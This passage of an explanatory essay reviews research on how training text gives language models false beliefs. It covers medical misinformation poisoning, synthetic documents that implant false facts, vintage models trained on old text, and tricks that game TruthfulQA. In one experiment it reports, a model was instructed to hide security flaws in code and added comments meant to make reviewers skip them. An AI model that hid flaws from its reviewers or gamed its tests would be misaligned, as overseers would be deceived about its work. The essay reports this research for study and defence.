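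The questions might have caused the pattern, because Lin and colleagues tested more than half of them on GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently answered correctly. However, larger models also did worse in a family not used in this selection. Rephrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

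The scoring also helped small models, because "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both counted as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers and so had more chances to be wrong. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give a vague reply. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on the Gopher model, gives the score for guessing as 22.6%.

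The trend did not last. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, write that larger models now tend to do better, apparently even before post-training, but are unsure how far this holds when such models write their own answers. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level on their new version of the test. They also note that models without post-training still score well below post-trained models that do equally well on tests of general ability.

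This reversal is compatible with how models are trained. A larger model can also learn that when a passage raises the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the answer that follows is usually no. Newer corpora may contain more such passages, including discussions of TruthfulQA itself. The gap that post-training closes suggests that models still have falsehoods to imitate, but a larger model evidently doesn't have to repeat more of them.

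High scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are weaker evidence than they seem. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. For example, several of the wrong answers to a question often mean the same thing, so the odd one out tends to be right. The new version offers only one true and one false answer per question. Most models scored at least as well on it, so they had probably not relied on this trick.

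Another clue can remain when there are only two answers. *Judging by the Cover*, a 2026 audit of truthfulness tests, found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. If the two openings were independent, then in pairs where only one answer began with a negation, that answer would be true about five times in six. A model could therefore do well on these pairs by denying anything that sounds like folklore.

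### Changing the share of false documents

TruthfulQA can't show that a model's corpus caused its answers, because nobody changed the corpus. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) did change it in *Layer of Truth*, though only in an additional round of training. They trained publicly available models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of statements that were false.

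When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more they gave it over 55% of the time, with a maximum of about 64%. Around a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. (The abstract says that shares from 50% upwards flipped more than 55% of the answers, but the results show this only at 90% and above.)

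The models' answers followed the share of false statements less closely than the chewing-gum arithmetic predicts. Even when every statement was false, the models gave some other answer more than a third of the time. They had already learned most of the facts in their original pretraining, so the new text had to overcome what they had learned. Churina and her co-authors also found that the models' preferences often stayed the same for a long time and then changed abruptly. That would happen if training gradually shifted the probabilities until the false answer became more likely than the true one.

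A model's errors on a subject depend on how much of the text about that subject is false, and that share can be large even if false documents are a tiny part of the corpus. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced or supplemented training text with medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the total. Harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens, or roughly a hundred books, which could easily be most of what the corpus contains on an obscure medical subject.

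In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used misinformation that had circulated on Facebook during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over the fires but charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of one model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76% of the text in this round of training.

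They then gave the models twelve prompts about the fires, such as a request for a public briefing, and ran the whole procedure three times. Models trained on the misleading posts falsely asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 of 36 answers, and those trained on the neutral text in 1 of 36. Of the 15 false answers from the misleading posts, 13 came from the ten prompts that never mentioned arson. The number of false answers varied widely between the three runs, at 5, 2 and 8.

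This is good evidence that the misleading posts caused the error, because the corrected posts covered the same subject in the same amount of text. It doesn't show what a mixture of the two would do, which is closer to what a balanced corpus would contain. Churina and her co-authors' results suggest that such a mixture would reduce the error without removing it.

### More false text and later corrections

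Adding more false documents usually strengthens a model's error up to a point. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts and measured how often it then treated them as true. The rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes similar training with up to 40,000 documents. The models typically began to answer in line with a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. More outlandish falsehoods took more documents. This fits the comparison with Solomon, since a person who follows Bayes' rule also needs more testimony for a claim that seems unlikely at the start. The arithmetic is still the best evidence on whether more of the same skewed text leaves the error in place, because neither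 experiment tested this directly by increasing the total amount of text while keeping the proportion of true and false text fixed.

A model may repeat a falsehood but fail to use it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country they chose. In direct comparisons, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of cases. The researchers then asked the models a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was one of four cities, and used a fixed rule to choose one of eight cities based on the answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on the true capitals.

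Solomon's belief that women are bad at abstract thought will probably lead him to doubt a woman's proof, pass her over for a bookkeeping job and advise his daughter against mathematics. The models had learned to complete certain sentences with "Berlin", but this had much less influence on their answers to other questions about the capital of France.

Training on the false statements still caused errors that direct questions did not reveal. The rule that chose a capital based on a model's other answers was correct less often for all eight models. For one model, the rule's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, mostly because it chose cities that were neither the true nor the false capital. When Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on the true statements, the models named the right capitals again, but the rule's accuracy did not recover. A developer who checked only whether the model said "Paris"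 again would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

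## Whether models learn which sources to trust

In the chewing-gum example, a model that recognised medical textbooks could predict the true ending after a textbook passage and the false one after a passage of folklore. The reliability of most documents is harder to judge, but a writer who gets one fact wrong may well get others wrong too, so a model could use one mistake to predict others.

### Falsehoods in the same document

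In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second, so training on text rewards it for tracking whether earlier claims are true.

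Their evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled how certain it was that each event happened. Of 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the certain-false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. So if one mention in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from about 2% to about 4%.

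This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. In "Police did not arrest the driver", the arrest is labelled certain-false, though the sentence may be true. The figures show that denials cluster in news articles. Errors probably cluster too, since a website that sells one quack remedy usually sells several, but the figures don't measure that.

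### How a small model separates true from false

To find out what a model would do if the hypothesis were right, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial text. Each line gives a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the computer draws both at random, and the line might read "France, Lima, Japan, Oslo". A model that has memorised the capitals can tell from the first pair whether to expect "Tokyo" in the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers its average loss on the last word by

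$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit if half the lines are false, but only 0.08 bits if 1% are.

The simplest model they analyse has a single layer and represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. After it has processed a subject *x* and an attribute *y*, its layer has added up

$$\zeta(x,y)=-\alpha\,e_x+\alpha\,e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta\,u_{g(x)}-\beta\,u_y$$

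where *e* marks the vector for a word as input and *u* the vector for a word as a prediction. The correct attribute of *x* is *g*(*x*), and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that *y* really belongs to. (The coefficients can differ, but equal ones keep the formula short.) If *y* is correct, the terms cancel and nothing is left. If *y* is wrong, all four terms remain. The model then rescales the whole vector to a standard length. After a correct pair, this magnifies the part that predicts "Tokyo", so the model predicts it confidently. After a wrong pair, the leftover terms take up much of the length, and the model spreads its prediction over many answers.

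Models learned this late in training. With 512 subjects and 1% false lines, the model memorised the correct attributes within its first 1,000 batches, but for a long time it still predicted them even after a wrong pair. A simple classifier could tell true lines from false ones by the model's internal numbers only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute after a wrong pair. Small models trained on short English sentences about real people and places went through the same two phases.

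Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a publicly available model trained on ordinary text. They had it complete statements about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true statements of the same kind as after two false ones. When they shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that separates true from false statements, the correct answer became more likely, even after false statements. The model evidently does something like tracking the truthfulness of a passage, though it may have learned to do so in a different way from models trained on the artificial text.

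After two mistakes in a passage, a language model assigns a higher probability to a third, so it is more likely to make one itself if its task is to continue the passage. This differs somewhat from losing trust in a source, as a person does when he catches a neighbour in two mistakes and doubts the neighbour's third claim.

### Cues from style and labels

An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Joshi and colleagues, suggested that models group writers who share features into "personas", some more truthful than others. A model could then treat a new statement as more likely to be true if it was written like an encyclopaedia entry than if it was written like a social media post, even on a subject that neither kind of writer had covered in the corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models had no such cues, because the true and false lines differed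 only in their facts, but they still learned to separate the two.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model's experience with a source affects what it later learns from that source (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023). They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The training text contained questions and answers about xyz, and separate definitions that said who xyz was. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

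The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, all correct and each with one of the two tags, but without any questions. Afterwards it was better at answering questions about the people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion. On one test, the model learned even more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this result.

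The second tag worked much like a label saying "this is false", but it only partly protected the model. The model did slightly worse on people with false definitions than on people with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false information even though ignoring it would have improved its predictions. The researchers suspect that it linked the alias and the wrong name because they appeared together. A warning in plain English might work better than a random tag, since a pretrained model has already seen many such warnings, but any document that says a claim is false still has to contain the claim.

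Other studies have examined how models handle documents that contradict one another. *Formality is Favored* (Li et al., 2024) reports that models trained on conflicting information prefer the version in formal text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines conflicts among the passages that a model receives along with a question. The 13 models tested preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse this preference. This closely resembles the double counting that Enke and Zimmermann found in people.

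A model can also know a source's reputation without using it when it answers. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models are moderately good at reproducing human ratings of source reliability. The paper tests whether a model changes its answers according to a website's reliability or merely its popularity, by varying the two separately.

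### When the reliable sources are wrong

Tracking reliability works well against falsehoods that come mostly from writers who are wrong about other things too. Suppose 40% of documents come from careful writers, who repeat the chewing-gum myth 5% of the time and get 2% of their other facts wrong. The other 60% come from careless writers, who repeat the myth 95% of the time and get half of their other facts wrong. The myth appears in 59% of the documents that discuss the subject, so a model that ignored the source would favour it. But after a writer has made four correct statements about other things, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the writer is careful, and the probability that they will repeat the myth drops to 13%.

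In a culture like Solomon's, careful writers share the error, so a model that is better at recognising them predicts the error more confidently. Suppose 95% of careful writers write that women are worse at abstract thought, while careless ones write whatever occurs to them and are right half the time. A model that ignored the source would give the false claim a probability of 68%. A model that tracked reliability would raise it to 91% after four correct statements about crops and roads from the same writer.

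Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this effect in one variation, where the reliable tag sometimes marked false definitions and the unreliable tag sometimes marked true ones. When the reliable tag was right often enough, the model absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones.

These models have no access to the truth except through the text. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject, and the false ones are random. If nearly all the writers of a corpus made the same mistake, a model would treat the mistake as true and a correct statement as a sign of an unreliable document. Krestnikov's experiments with coherent errors fit this, since training gave the truth almost no advantage over most consistent falsehoods.

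A broader corpus could help if it contained enough other writing about women's abilities. The model could then learn that village authors are reliable about crops and unreliable about women. It would still predict the falsehood whenever a passage sounded like a village author's writing.

### Training a model on invented documents

By writing the sources themselves, researchers can test more directly how a model responds when all its sources agree on a falsehood. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) wanted to plant false beliefs for safety research, for example so that a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment. They started with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model listed the key facts of that world and the types of documents that might mention them, such as news articles or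 textbooks. It developed more specific ideas for each type, wrote several documents for each idea, and revised them for consistency and realism. The researchers then trained another model on about 40,000 of these documents, in the same way as in pretraining.

One set of documents said that professional bakers bake cakes with frozen butter at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Others were about recent events or the laws of physics. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if its behavior is consistent with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any stronger sense.

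Consistency among the documents mattered a lot. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the false belief. They later found that a bug had prevented the model that wrote the first drafts from receiving the description of the invented world, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum and colleagues, likewise found that making documents more consistent and direct helped much more than making them realistic.

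The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the resulting beliefs were equally strong. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened them somewhat on some tests. The result on authority seems to conflict with the experiment on tags, perhaps because no document here contradicted the others, so the model did not have to choose between conflicting claims. The beliefs may also have been about as strong as they could get, since 10,000 documents were already enough for the more plausible claims.

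With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, a model trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the false claim as well as a model trained on many kinds of documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in other contexts. Lack of variety may explain why the models that had learned that Berlin is the capital of France from 1,000 similar sentences made so little use of the claim elsewhere.

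### Which falsehoods take hold

A model that repeats a claim when asked might only be parroting it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure what they call belief depth in three ways. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which the claim should affect because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The second, robustness, is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument. The third is whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembles its representations of things it learned in pretraining.

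They compared training on documents with two other methods, using 24 false claims and a model with 70 billion parameters. Editing the model's stored facts directly worked poorly throughout. Instructing the model to accept the claim, in a text placed before the conversation, made it use the claim widely but give it up under pressure. Training on documents mostly produced beliefs that passed both kinds of test. How well it worked depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

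| Kind of false claim | Example | Belief under challenge | Could a probe tell it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survived | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived | Yes |
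| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile | Yes |

The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how deeply the belief would take hold. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility, when asked for one, predicted this less well.

The probe results in the last column need careful interpretation. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to sort statements into true and false. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when the researchers had only instructed the model to accept the claim, so it can't distinguish a deep belief from a shallow one. The probes in the table were a stricter test, run on a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true claims from invented documents. Even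 these probes may have detected something other than falsehood, such as words that express surprise, which are more common in the documents for false claims than in ordinary web text.

### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This weakened the implanted beliefs only slightly. They also had a second model argue against each claim for four turns and point out contradictions. Most of the trained models kept their position, often trying to persuade the other model with details from the documents.

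Prompting a model to reason more did not consistently weaken its false beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on six of the false claims. They then prompted it to reason for longer and to look for contradictions, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Once it had stated an early conclusion, true or false, it rarely revised it. The researchers suggest that current training in reasoning gives models no incentive to criticise their existing beliefs.

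More thought would not help Solomon much either, since he would be reasoning from the same testimony. The models' errors in these experiments are harder to justify, because the models had learned the right baking temperature in pretraining, as well as physics that contradicts an inverse cube law. People who believed conspiracy theories became noticeably less confident after a few minutes of argument with a chatbot, whereas most of these models kept their false beliefs. But the comparison is loose, because the chatbot's arguments were about the real world and the models had 40,000 documents of supporting detail to draw on.

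### Beliefs that hold in one setting only

Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when they showed it descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the correct one. Across their experiments, this comparison exposed more of the false beliefs when the claims were less plausible.

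A model can even act on a claim it rejects. Wang and colleagues taught a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", and instructed it to hide security flaws in its programs. The model sometimes added such comments, although it nearly always recognised the claim as false when it compared it with an alternative description. Stating the claim in the model's instructions had the same effect, so this behaviour didn't require a deep belief.

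*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of this work, concludes that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Which tendency matters depends on the purpose. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot for a dose relies on its direct answer, so the model's ability to spot a wrong dose in a side-by-side comparison doesn't help him.

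People can be inconsistent in this way too, but training a model on a falsehood can also weaken its general ability to tell real things from made-up ones. Solomon's mistake about women doesn't have this effect on him. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested how well models distinguish real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of this ability, though their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

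The same paper tried to detect disbelief without relying on the model's answers. It translated the numbers in a model's middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up as the model wrote. They came up for false claims the model had not been trained on, but hardly at all for false claims it had learned from documents. At least by this measure, the model did not internally represent a learned claim as false while repeating it.

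Even so, an implanted belief may not have the effect researchers want. Models that learn to reward hack, or earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. According to the paper's full title, the documents did not protect the model. The claim in these documents concerned what is acceptable as well as what is true, whereas Slocum and colleagues had tested only isolated facts.

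## Models trained on the writing of one period or one government

Researchers invented the documents in those experiments, but real cultures also produce large bodies of writing that share the same errors. Some developers have trained models only on text from before a chosen date, which leaves out later corrections. Many current models also learn from text written under governments that control the press.

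A model trained only on text written up to a chosen date is called a vintage model. It resembles Solomon more than an ordinary model does, because its corpus can include a refutation of a popular falsehood only if someone had written it by that date.

### Building a model of 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, which are out of copyright in the United States. Software transcribed this text from scans of paper originals, often badly. In their tests, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes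 inserts modern facts.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library.

Post-training is awkward for such models because the usual examples of good answers come from people and chatbots of the 2020s. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had one of Anthropic's Claude models rate Talkie's answers and another converse with it, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour more modern. After this training, a smaller version of Talkie wrote its answers as listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each example answer to contain only words from a particular passage written before 1914 and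 a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

### How later knowledge gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for phrases that looked too modern, but such a filter can miss a recent introduction to an old book or a text with the wrong date in a catalogue.

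Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to later volumes of some old journals, which had passed the date filter because library catalogues may date a journal by the year it began.

Dating is harder still for classical Chinese, because the open collections carry no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted a corpus that ended in 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The corpus contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Liu then re-dated more than 9,000 books and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later people and reigns. A search for other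 signs of late writing still found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

These leaks could hide a false belief. If a few modern footnotes correct a medical error, the model may seem less misled than a reader of the period would have been. Luo and colleagues add that social values from after 1913 could have leaked into their model and would be hard to detect.

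### What surprise measures

To check whether a cutoff has worked, researchers measure how improbable a model finds short descriptions of historical events. They call this surprise and express it in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

If two 100-letter descriptions score 1.0 and 1.2 bits per letter, the model assigns the second a probability about a million times lower, because the difference adds up to 20 bits and 2^20 is about a million.

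Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia, dated between 1700 and 2025. Surprise began to rise around each vintage model's cutoff, but stayed roughly flat for a modern model. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises Talkie's developers for claiming that their model can forecast without giving others the means to repeat the experiment. Luo and colleagues' results support the finding that surprise rises, but the rise shows only that a model lacks later information, not that it can predict events.

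A model's surprise can also start rising before its cutoff. Liu scored Lüshi-1840 on court annals compiled long after the events, and divided its surprise by a modern model's surprise at the same text. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, whereas the same comparison between modern general-purpose models gave about 1.00. But the ratio was already rising for events from the 1770s onward, probably because the court chronicles that supply most of the corpus's material on that dynasty stop in 1820. In a pair of smaller models, adding later court records to the corpus lowered the later-to-earlier ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ at the 1820s, where the added records start. So surprise depends on how well the corpus covers a period. None of these tests detected the late material that Liu knew was still in the corpus.

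Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of their events. Talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM 6.2%. No model correctly explained and dated more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or correctly explained more than 0.9% when the date was ignored. These low scores suggest that little later information leaked into Talkie's training data. They are weaker evidence for TypewriterLM, which recalled only about 6% of the events its corpus should cover and so would probably fail to recall most leaked events too.

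### Not knowing and being wrong

A model can assign a low probability to a true statement because it has no information about it or because it has learned something false. In the 1920s, biologists came to accept that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and the correct number, 46, became established only in 1956. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text from before 1931 how many there are. If it spreads its probability over dozens of numbers, it is ignorant. If it puts most of its probability on 48, it has the false belief of its time. If it answers 46, the most likely explanation is that later text leaked into its training data. In the first two cases, the model would assign 46 a low probability, so a score based on that probability alone could not distinguish ignorance from false belief.

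Lüshi-1840 provides an example of ignorance. Liu prompted it with "The fire-wheel carriage is", using a mid-nineteenth-century term for the train. The model's output was that the carriage gets its name from having the force of fire. This is a guess based on the words in the term, and the model's corpus need not have contained any false claim about trains.

No published test appears to have asked a vintage model about the false science or medicine of its time. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came close in *Time Machine Experiments*, when they searched old opinion polls for questions to put to Talkie. They found a question about whether cigarette smoking is a cause of lung cancer, but rejected it because they wanted moral judgements rather than factual ones. The chewing-gum arithmetic leads to the untested prediction that Talkie would repeat a medical error if most writers before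 1931 made it.

### Talkie's moral judgements

Yakura and colleagues turned twelve of the poll questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". Talkie completed each with a one-word verdict followed by a reason. It called interracial marriage unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and hitting a disobedient child justifiable because it keeps the child from doing worse. Both reasons are causal claims as well as moral opinions, and they closely resemble what Solomon's neighbours told him about women.

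Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each sentence and generally used one that took the more common side. Talkie's answers were divided on euthanasia and on hitting children. Talkie took the opposite side from GPT-5.5, a modern model, on ten of the twelve questions. This exaggerates how far the two models differ in general, because the researchers deliberately picked contested subjects. GPT-5.5 had also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they made it choose.

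A comparison with old Gallup polls tested whether Talkie's opinions were typical of the period. Talkie sided with the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because the poll asked about a particular case. Random guessing would match the majority on at least five of eight questions 36% of the time. The polls are also later than Talkie's corpus, some by decades, so public opinion may have changed in between. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence of how well Talkie represents the people of 1930.

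*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, gives examples of both a prejudice from the corpus and a model's own invention. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure in hostile writing of the time. The larger model wrote like a demographer but contradicted itself, giving a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, a figure of 82,000 for the whole province. The tavern-keeper is a coherent error that many writers shared, while the contradictory figures look more like GPT-3's failed multiplication. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. These samples show that the models can produce the prejudice, but one of each kind is too few to show how often they do.

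### New evidence for a model of 1900

Michael Hla, who built a vintage model called GPT-1900, tried to get it to reason beyond what its corpus taught. He trained it on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then on more physics texts. He also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The prompts described observations that the physics of the time could not explain, and the model had to work out why. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's page for one version, lists observations including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. Attempts to explain the first two led physicists to quantum theory.

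That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The 0.58 comes from the point in training where the model scored highest on that evaluation, and choosing the score this way tends to overstate a model's ability. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how the model would have scored before it was trained with rewards.

The rewards are a bigger problem. If a traveller described an experiment to Solomon and he changed his mind, we could credit the evidence. But GPT-1900 received rewards over hundreds of training steps, and if these favoured explanations that later physicists would accept, it learned some of what those physicists knew from the rewards. Luo and colleagues also point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely, so it could have learned some twentieth-century physics from those answers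 too.

A programming test of other vintage models provides cleaner evidence, but of a much easier task. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of Python code and 100 attempts to write each new function. One model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It learned this from the examples, without rewards. All the correct programs were a single simple line or a small change to an example, and models trained on the web did far better. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, but these results fall far short of that.

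### Whose views survive in print

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts of 1831–1930 to test how well models represent the past. Most questions that depend on a point of view name a particular kind of writer, because people in 1876 disagreed with one another as much as people do now. For one question, a model must choose the answer that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922 about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it and had founded a college long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 British government report that credits Macaulay. Both views were in print, so a model that had learned only what people of the time tended to write could easily choose the wrong one.

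The benchmark either checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, or has the model write its own answer, which other models then judge. The scores below run from 0 to 100, but scores from the two methods aren't comparable. Talkie's modern twin has the same design and amount of training but learned from web text.

| Model | Method | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
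|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Probabilities | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | Probabilities | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, trained to converse | Own answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the corpus shapes what a model predicts people will say, since little else differs between the twins. Part of the gap comes from style, because a modern model assigns low probability to old-fashioned wording whatever its content. Style matters less for the knowledge questions, where answers tend to be shorter. Many of those answers come from reference books of the time, and the benchmark counts the period's answer as correct whether or not it is true. But it doesn't score the period's errors separately, so it can't replace the missing test of false beliefs.

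OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading modern model, does far better than Talkie when both write their own answers. It still falls short of real period writing, which would average about 90 on the questions that allow partial credit. When asked for something from 1884, it usually writes in a style that matches a date within four years of 1884. But Underwood and colleagues find that models like this exaggerate the differences between past and present. They add "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them and make female characters excessively pious. One possible cause is selective reporting. Later writers have more reason to mention what was strange about the Victorians than what was ordinary, and a modern corpus contains a lot of later writing.

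Even a perfect score would not show that a model represents what most people thought. Underwood and colleagues point out that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites, and that a model of a random person on the streets of 1850 would need a quite different test. They looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in Bombay and Tokyo, but nobody can add the views of people who never wrote anything down. A model trained on the pamphlets of American slaveholders would reproduce, and could reproduce very accurately, their claim that slaves were content.

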